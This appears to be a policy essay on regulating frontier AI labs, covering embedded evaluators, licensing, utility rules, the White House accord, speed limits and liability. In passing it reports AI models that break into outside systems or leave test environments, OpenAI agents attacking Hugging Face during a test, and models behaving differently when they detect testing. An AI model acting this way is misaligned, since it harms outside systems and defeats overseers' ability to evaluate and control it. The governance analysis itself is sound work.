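Suppliers of chips and cloud services could stop a lab within days, but they earn more when it grows. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Google, another supplier, bought about $10 billion of shares, still offers Anthropic up to $10 billion more in financing, and sells competing models. A supplier with these interests has little reason to demand a pause for the public's sake.

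Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private sale. That makes it less dependent on any one lender, but the money would cover less than a sixth of its spending commitments. It still needs its suppliers' cooperation. To avoid that need, a lab would have to own its data centres and chip supply.

Staff are harder to replace than money, at least for now. The revolt at OpenAI showed that employees can defeat a board, although they did so to restore a chief executive, not to slow the company down. Resignations over safety, such as Jan Leike's in 2024, have drawn public attention without stopping a training run. This leverage will shrink if AI does more of the work. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 equally productive researchers resign. The lab loses 20% of its research output if people do all the research, but only 2% if AI does 90% of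 it. Anthropic says its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are the labs' main answer to the criticism that outsiders cannot see what labs do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier lab admit a team of them. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

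Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-like access in October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the lab they assess (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

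An early test of this openness had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

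METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The redactions make it hard for readers to judge who is right.

Market position also affects these redactions. A lab with rivals a few weeks behind has a strong commercial reason to hide its research methods. A lab whose advantage came from long contracts and products that are hard to replace could reveal more without losing customers, but it would also risk less by refusing to disclose.

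OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman promised employee-like access in September, and in November the company announced assessments by four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own training or safeguards (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. The other two groups are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

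Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence might stay silent as a result. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

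Both programmes are voluntary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects companies to capture evaluators who lack that support, as Enron captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An evaluator paid a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

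The large donations METR receives may reduce the problem of pay, and the evaluators' public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that the company has not captured them so far. Expelling them would also hurt its reputation. But that harm matters much less to a lab whose customers have nowhere else to go, so a voluntary arrangement is weakest when the lab is dominant. An evaluator with a legal right to stay would not depend on the lab's goodwill.

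More broadly, Karpf objects to labs setting their own pace at all. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf suggests that existing agencies could act instead, citing Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

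Amodei also wants governments to require other frontier labs to admit evaluators, and accepts that some forms of coordination need government support. The two disagree more about who should design the rules than about whether the state should be involved. Labs have the technical knowledge to write workable rules, but a leading lab will tend to favour requirements it already meets and its rivals do not. Legislators could use the labs' evidence and make the final decision themselves, but they would need their own experts. Otherwise, their main source of advice would still be the lab they were trying to regulate.

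## Licensing and public-utility regulation for a concentrated market

For more than a century, governments have regulated firms with few competitors, such as railways and electricity suppliers. Public-utility regulation controls how such a firm treats its customers, for example by limiting its prices. Licensing requires firms to get permission before they do something dangerous, such as selling a new drug. Utility rules make sense for frontier labs only if the market has room for only one or a few of them. Licensing can be justified however many labs compete, because a dangerous model can harm people other than the lab and its customers.

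### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train, customers want it to do 10 billion tasks, and each task costs $1 to run. One lab could do all the work for an average of $2 a task. If two labs each trained a model and split the market, the average would be $3, because customers would be paying for training twice.

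Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models have this cost structure. They are expensive to train and cheap to run, and one model can serve many industries with small changes. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described "fierce competition". Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had produced a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek later matched or beat the American labs with a fraction of their resources.

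Korinek and Vipra still see pressure towards monopoly, because spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. In an invented example, customers pay $60 billion a year more than the models cost to run, and each lab has to spend $10 billion a year on training, so the market has room for six labs. If the customers' $60 billion doubles every year while each lab's training bill triples, there is room for only one lab after three years.

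| Year | Money available for training | Training cost per lab | Labs that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60bn | $10bn | 6 |
| 1 | $120bn | $30bn | 4 |
| 2 | $240bn | $90bn | 2 |
| 3 | $480bn | $270bn | 1 |

If the market quadrupled every year instead, it would have room for eight labs after one year. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, though some of that growth may have come from taking business from rivals.

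AI that speeds up AI research could also create a monopoly, since the lab with the best internal model would build the next one fastest. The top labs are still close in capability, so frontier AI doesn't look like a natural monopoly now, but it could become one.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases, which usually come after the harm and deal with one company at a time. They point out that the layers beneath the models are already concentrated, with three companies dominating cloud computing. Some rules set in advance are also slow to take effect. Korinek and Vipra note that under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before it counts as one, which is long enough for six labs to become one in the example above.

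### What utility rules would do for safety

Most of the tools that Narechania and Sitaraman describe are about price and access.

| Rule | Precedent | What it could mean for AI | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | American electricity suppliers may not give any customer undue preference | Labs and cloud companies serve similar customers on the same terms | Can conflict with a limited release |
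| Separate business lines | A 1906 law stopped American railways from carrying most goods of companies they had a stake in | A cloud company cannot also sell AI models | Can cut off money for research |
| Price control | Regulators let a utility recover its costs plus a reasonable return | A regulator approves a lab's prices | Can pay for safety work |
| Interoperability | Telephone customers keep their number when they switch company | Software written for one model works with another | Makes it easier to leave a careless lab |
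| Public option | Japan planned a public supercomputer for AI companies | A government sells computing power alongside private firms | Could supply outside safety researchers |

Equal access is the utility requirement that is hardest to reconcile with safety. Under a strict duty to treat customers alike, Anthropic might have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone who could pay. Vipra and Korinek raise the opposite concern, that OpenAI gave companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley an advantage over their competitors by offering them GPT-4 early. A competition regulator could therefore treat a restricted release as favouritism even if a safety regulator considered it cautious. Utility law usually forbids only *undue* preference, so it could allow an exception for dangerous capabilities, but somebody would have to decide which capabilities qualify.

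Separating business lines is easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. Vipra and Korinek consider, as a last resort, barring investors in frontier labs from investing in businesses such as search or computing power. That would limit Google's power over its rivals, but such a ban would have cut DeepMind off from the search profits that paid for its early research.

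Utility regulation bears most directly on safety through its rules on service quality. A monopolist can let quality slip because its customers have nowhere else to go, so regulators set minimum standards and check that they are met. Vipra and Korinek would include safety standards, audits and compulsory disclosure in these rules. They also suggest that regulators could require labs to invest in safety research in proportion to the risk, much as banks must hold capital. If the requirement were 5% of training costs, a lab that spent $10 billion on training would have to spend $500 million on safety research. This rule would work with any number of labs, though regulators would first need a definition of safety research that labs could not stretch.

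### How price control could pay for safety

Under rate-of-return regulation, a firm's prices cover its operating costs plus a set return on the capital it has invested. Suppose a monopoly lab has $100 billion of capital and $30 billion of annual operating costs. The regulator allows a 10% return, but investors would accept 8%. The lab is considering adding either $2 billion a year of safety research or $20 billion of data centres. For simplicity, the table leaves out the data centres' running costs and depreciation.

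| | What customers pay per year | Allowed profit | Profit above what investors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40bn | $10bn | $2.0bn |
| With the safety research | $42bn | $10bn | $2.0bn |
| With the data centres | $42bn | $12bn | $2.4bn |

The safety research costs the owners nothing, because customers pay for it through higher prices, as telephone customers once paid for Bell Labs. An unregulated lab with the same prices would lose $2 billion of profit by funding the same research. But the regulated lab's owners don't gain from the research, so the lab may not do it unless its managers want to or the regulator requires it.

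The data centres cost customers just as much, and the owners gain $400 million a year even if nobody needs the extra capacity. Vipra and Korinek warn that an allowed return that is too high leads to over-investment. An unnecessary power station mostly wastes money, but a lab could use unnecessary data centres to train more powerful models sooner, so a rule meant to pay for safety could speed up the race.

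A regulator could remove this incentive by setting the return at exactly 8%, but it would have to know what return investors need in an industry where costs change every few months. If it set the return too low, the lab might save money by testing less. If the regulator reset prices only every three years, a lab that cancelled the $2 billion-a-year research programme just after a review could keep up to $6 billion before the next one.

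None of this would work in the present market. A regulator can allow a lab to charge more for safety, but it can't make customers pay when they can switch to a rival or download an open-weight model. Anthropic was already cutting prices in the third quarter of 2026, so it could hardly have passed on a large new cost to customers.

### Who would need a licence, and for what

Licensing does not depend on a lab's power over prices. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing, with risk assessments before deployment, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also testified in favour. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring developers to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents to keep a licence.

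Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that the model meets safety standards before wide release. A development licence would apply earlier and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. They favour considering both, because a model can leak before release and its developer may already be using it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a deployment licence alone would not have covered them.

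A government can license a whole company or each of its models. Regulators are less likely to revoke a company's licence because that penalty is harsher. At Anthropic's third-quarter scale, it would stop about $5.6 billion of sales a month and leave every customer without a supplier. Regulators could much more credibly threaten to refuse a licence for one new model, because that would cost the company perhaps $0.6 billion of monthly revenue growth for each month of delay, and customers could keep using the old models.

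Anthropic at first preferred laws that only required labs to disclose their safety practices and tests. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside evaluators would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

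Computing power is a convenient basis for a threshold because a lab knows how much it will use before training starts. But the threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100 units of computing power to train, the threshold is 50, and the amount needed halves every year. After two years, a developer could train the same model with 25 units and avoid testing. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more small firms. Distillation can also help a follower stay below the threshold.

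The tests are also less reliable than aircraft tests, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and the tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block about 14 models, only 4 of them dangerous, and approve 1 dangerous model. Because most of the blocked models would be safe, the labs' complaints would usually be justified, which could push the regulator to relax its standards.

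The power to refuse a licence can be abused, so Amodei would restrict it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The government's dispute with Anthropic over military use suggests that the danger is practical. Amodei would let either a public agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. If private organisations do it, a regulator would do better to assign them than to let labs choose, to avoid the leniency of New York's car inspections.

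### What Congress and the White House proposed in 2026

The American proposals of 2026 range from audits to bans on release. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Audits every six months could also miss a lot, since each of the top four labs had released or updated its best model within the previous three months when Korinek and Vipra checked in late 2024.

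A bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such a power would not delay safe models, but it would come too late for a model that has already escaped or been downloaded. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

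Also in July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea. By August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

The Senate draft that Reuters reported in September comes closest to Amodei's proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also override state AI laws, so if the government rarely used its power to block models, labs could end up with fewer effective obligations than before.

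The European Union has relied more on supervising AI companies than on requiring them to get permission. It began enforcing its AI Act on 2 August, and by 1 September the European Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and other matters, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

### The objection that licensing creates the moat

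Critics of licensing argue that it would protect the leading labs from competition. According to Mills, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, says the industry's calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme in which dominant labs "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone. Gomez was responding to Amodei's September essay on pacing, but his argument applies at least as well to licensing. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press accused the top companies of using safety to build "a wall or a moat".

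Much of the cost of complying with a licence is the same for a large firm as for a small one. If testing, security and paperwork cost $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $500 million. If regulators relied on the leading labs' expertise to design the tests, the standards could also suit those labs' methods and be impossible for others to meet. For example, no open-weight developer could satisfy a rule requiring the ability to withdraw a model after release.

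Licensed labs would earn higher profits and could spend part of them lobbying for stricter entry rules that would prolong their protection from competition. Vipra and Korinek expect concentration to increase this kind of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If frontier AI is not a natural monopoly, licensing could create a concentrated market where costs alone would not have, and governments might then need utility rules to control it.

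The critics also have interests, since Cohere competes with the labs that Gomez accuses. Siegler mentions the suspicion that labs want to slow down to shut out competitors, but also suggests that they may be short of computing power or afraid of losing control of their models. A rule can be good for the public even if a leading lab profits from it, so the design of the licence matters more than its supporters' motives.

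A high licensing threshold would spare the smallest firms. If only training runs costing more than $500 million needed a licence, and testing cost $20 million per model, testing would add at most 4% to the cost of a licensed run. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. To limit regulatory capture, they propose independent experts, a broad range of interest groups in rule-making, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. Even so, they accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

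A threshold does less for a firm that is about to catch up with the leaders. Such a firm would need its first licence just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have less money and experience than they did. Free testing by a public agency and published pass marks would help it more than an exemption it no longer qualified for.

Licensing can also shorten a lead. Suppose the leader's model is three months ahead of a follower's and approval takes two months. The leader's advantage in the market falls to one month if the follower's model is below the licensing threshold, but stays at three if both models need approval. So the leader has a commercial reason to want the threshold low enough to cover its closest rival's model, and a regulator has a safety reason to want the same if that model is nearly as dangerous. Korinek and Vipra think governments may have to give up some competition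 if AI comes to pose serious safety risks.

Some protection from competition could make a licence more effective by giving the lab more to lose. In the earlier banking example, raising future profits from 20 to 25 would be enough to stop a lab gambling, provided that it lost its licence after every failure. But a government would find it hardest to revoke a licence if it depended on only one or two licensed labs, so removing more competition would make the threat of revocation less credible.

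## Rules for a market of closely matched rivals

A government that can choose between several labs can refuse a licence to one without losing access to AI. But close rivals have more reason to rush, and a lab that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to the others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how little one lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe by acting alone. In Gan's baseline scenario, three racing labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows how far that chance falls if one lab cuts this share, and if all three do.

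| Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Chance if a common rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

A limit that one lab adopts alone achieves less than a third of what it would achieve as a common rule. Even when that lab almost stops, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, because they are still racing each other. A much milder common rule, one that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, would do better, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

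A common rule becomes more valuable as the number of rivals grows. In the same model, two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four or five would put in all the computing power not set aside for safety. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan holds the danger at any given speed constant, so the whole increase comes from labs racing harder.

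### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Several of them had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or reached beyond test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that the signatories agreed to set up:

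1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and oversees the repairs.

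This arrangement resembles the way banks check their own risk-taking, except that no regulator oversees it. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish what the auditors find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text leaves open whether the four layers will later become law.

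The accord also sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could lower the risk, but each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. In the model, if every lab raised its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would cancel out part of the benefit by racing faster, since better safety makes speed less dangerous to them. If the labs also had a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%.

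Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But labs would respond by speeding up, so it would fall only to 66%. These figures depend on an illustrative scenario, and the model does not measure how well auditors detect problems. But even if all six companies followed the accord perfectly, they would still have an incentive to race.

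A rule that slows the race therefore has to limit development itself, not just require precautions. It also has to cover labs' internal work, because if it limited only public release dates, labs could keep racing in private and use each new model to build the next. Rivals also need a way to check each other's compliance. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly gained three months on two evenly matched competitors would raise its chance of winning from 33% to about 39%.

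### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed rules that go further than the accord in his November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles, which would apply to every frontier lab:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
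- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.
- Embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

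The first three principles would mostly make precautions like those in the accord legally required, and would add a power to stop dangerous models. The last two would directly limit the speed of AI development. Amodei argues that companies cannot achieve this by regulating themselves, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

One form of speed limit is a waiting period before a lab can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. If the new model would double the speed of research, a lab would lose 30 days of progress during a 60-day wait and 45 during a 90-day wait. A wait of that length would give evaluators about as much time as GPT-4's testers needed to discover some of its dangerous abilities.

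As with the 14-day rule, the time lost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the speedup is only 10%, a 90-day wait sets research back by about eight days, so Amodei's list also needs a limit on the industry's overall pace.

A lab could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a significant advance. Ten successive improvements of 10% would make a model 2.6 times as capable on the regulator's scale. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period, rather than with the one just before it.

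Any such rule would need enforcement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal included civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious security incidents. It also included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that labs could not pick the most lenient one. The accord has none of these provisions, and its third layer would be much more convincing if it included the evaluator system.

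Congress may take up some of these ideas in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.

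### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting the models themselves. Under their plan, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful labs do not fall behind, and says its pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

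The plan resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which evenly matched firms raise their capabilities only as fast as safety improves. To follow it, firms must agree on where the safety threshold is, so they need a common measure of capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The limits could depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

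To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

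The measure takes little compute, and a lab can calculate it during training, long before anyone knows which products will use the model. Labs would have to use the same secret texts and adjust for the different ways their models divide text into tokens.

But perplexity doesn't measure some of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could move its computing power to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable.

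Labs could also game perplexity more easily than an ordinary benchmark. Labs usually want high scores, but under a limit they would want their models to look weak, and it is much easier to make a model predict text badly than well. An evaluator would have to test the version the lab actually used. It would also be safer to combine perplexity with other measures, including tests of specific dangerous skills.

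Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The plan also leaves open whether the same limit would hold back every lab until the whole industry is ready, or evaluators would approve labs one at a time. A shared limit would make the leader wait while its rivals catch up. If labs were approved individually, the first with good enough safeguards could move ahead. Safety research would then help a lab win the race, although labs would also have a strong reason to rush their evaluators.

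Closely matched labs have little to lose from waiting together, so a single limit should be easiest to agree on in a market like today's. A lab a year ahead would probably resist it.

### When slowing down together breaks competition law

Antitrust law often forbids agreements among competitors, and an agreement between labs to slow down would be one. American courts generally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the motive. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards. An agreement on common safety tests would fit those categories much better than an agreement to postpone new models.

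The suspicion is reasonable, because labs could profit from slowing down even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose three labs each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, and competition would force them to pass all the benefits on to customers. If they agree not to build these models, each saves $10 billion and can keep charging today's prices. An official who saw only the agreement could not tell whether the labs wanted safety or higher profits.

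A lab that does less research can use more of its computing power to serve customers, so they might get more use of today's models while waiting longer for better ones. Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off overall. Gan suggests distinguishing safety standards and limits on research from agreements on price or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

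Even the accord could raise antitrust concerns. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning about such meetings. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The simplest solution is for the government to set the limit itself, so that labs obey a law instead of making a deal with each other. If Congress cannot pass one in time, it could exempt agreements on safety and pace from antitrust law. An exemption would be faster, but it would let the leading labs write rules that suited them, such as a testing standard that no smaller competitor could afford. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the exemption strictly to pace and safety, requiring a regulator to attend the talks, publishing the agreements and setting an expiry date. Labs should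 also have to show what safety work they did with the extra time, because otherwise the delay would look much more like the work of a cartel.

### What liability can do, and what it misses

Liability avoids the antitrust problem because labs do not have to agree on anything. Each lab knows it may have to pay for harm it causes, and a court can apply the same standard to all of them. Liability also leaves labs free to find the cheapest way to prevent harm, whereas a regulator might require a test that soon becomes outdated.

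Liability can work well for ordinary accidents. If skipping a test creates a 10% chance of $500 million in damage, a lab that expects to pay for all of the damage will spend up to $50 million on the test, however close its rivals are. The incentive weakens when victims cannot prove which model caused the harm, or when a lawsuit takes five years and the race may end within two.

Liability deters a lab much less once the damage exceeds what the lab owns. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to society. It saves the owners of a $500 billion lab an expected $5 billion, but it saves the owners of a $20 billion lab only $200 million. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the larger lab takes it and the smaller one doesn't. Liability law may therefore fail to deter a follower with few assets from being reckless, even when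 it deters a rich leader.

Owners also have no financial reason to reduce the damage from an accident if the lab would still go bankrupt. An emergency shutdown system that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save the public $700 billion, but it would save the owners of a $200 billion lab nothing, because either amount would bankrupt the lab.

Courts could partly correct this by awarding extra damages for near misses. If an escaped model did $50 million of harm but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the lab could pay a further $1 billion for that risk while it was still solvent. But someone would have to estimate the chance, and with so few precedents, the lab's experts and the victims' experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Compulsory insurance would also make labs pay in advance, up to the amount insurers can cover.

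Liability is therefore a useful addition to a common rule, mainly for accidents whose damages a lab could afford to pay. It cannot replace a limit on speed when the main danger is a catastrophe that would bankrupt the lab or leave no court to hear the case.

### Rivals outside the rule

A common rule in the United States would not bind Chinese labs. Their best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. If American labs slow down, the time until the followers catch up is

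current lead / (followers' speed − American labs' speed)

where a speed of 100% means one month of normal progress per month.

| Lead at the start | American labs' speed | Followers' speed | Time until followers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 100% | 15 months |
| 3 months | 50% | 100% | 6 months |
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 12 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% | 24 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 75% | 48 months |

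With a three-month lead, American labs could halve their speed for only six months before the followers caught up. Amodei hopes that pacing could gain an extra year or two for alignment research, which would require either a longer lead or slower followers. The table may understate how long the labs could slow down, because followers that depend on copying American models would slow down too.

Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanton, Amodei would also stop Chinese labs from renting computing power in foreign data centres, protect American labs' model weights and research secrets, and crack down on distillation. In the table, the time available doubles when controls cut the followers' speed by a quarter.

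Export controls cannot remove models that people have already downloaded, and better training methods let a lab do more with the chips it has. The controls could also increase the danger if they made the rivalry more hostile, since Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a very hostile laggard may become more reckless as the gap widens.

An agreement with China would address the problem more directly. Amodei included international coordination in his September plan but warned that compliance would be hard to verify. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it could help each government learn about accidents that give both a reason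 to slow down.

Enforcement would be harder still if frontier models became a commodity that dozens of companies could build. A regulator could not put evaluators inside all of them, and many would have too few assets for liability to deter them. The regulator could more easily supervise the few companies that sell advanced chips and cloud computing. It could require them to report very large training runs and refuse customers who had not met safety standards. Nvidia, the most important chip supplier, signed the accord and is therefore already part of the discussion, although it earns more when its customers train more. These checks would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training became cheaper.

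The best rule therefore depends on how many labs are near the frontier and how much they earn.

| Market | Main safety danger | Instrument that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant lab | Nobody outside the lab can check or overrule it | A licence for each new model, and evaluators with a legal right to stay | The government may depend on the lab too much to punish it |
| A few close rivals | Each lab rushes because the others do | A common limit on speed, which embedded evaluators check | Labs outside the rule catch up |
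| A commoditized market | Developers cannot afford precautions, and anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards | Safety standards that chip and cloud suppliers enforce, with compulsory insurance | Cheaper training lets developers avoid the suppliers' checks |
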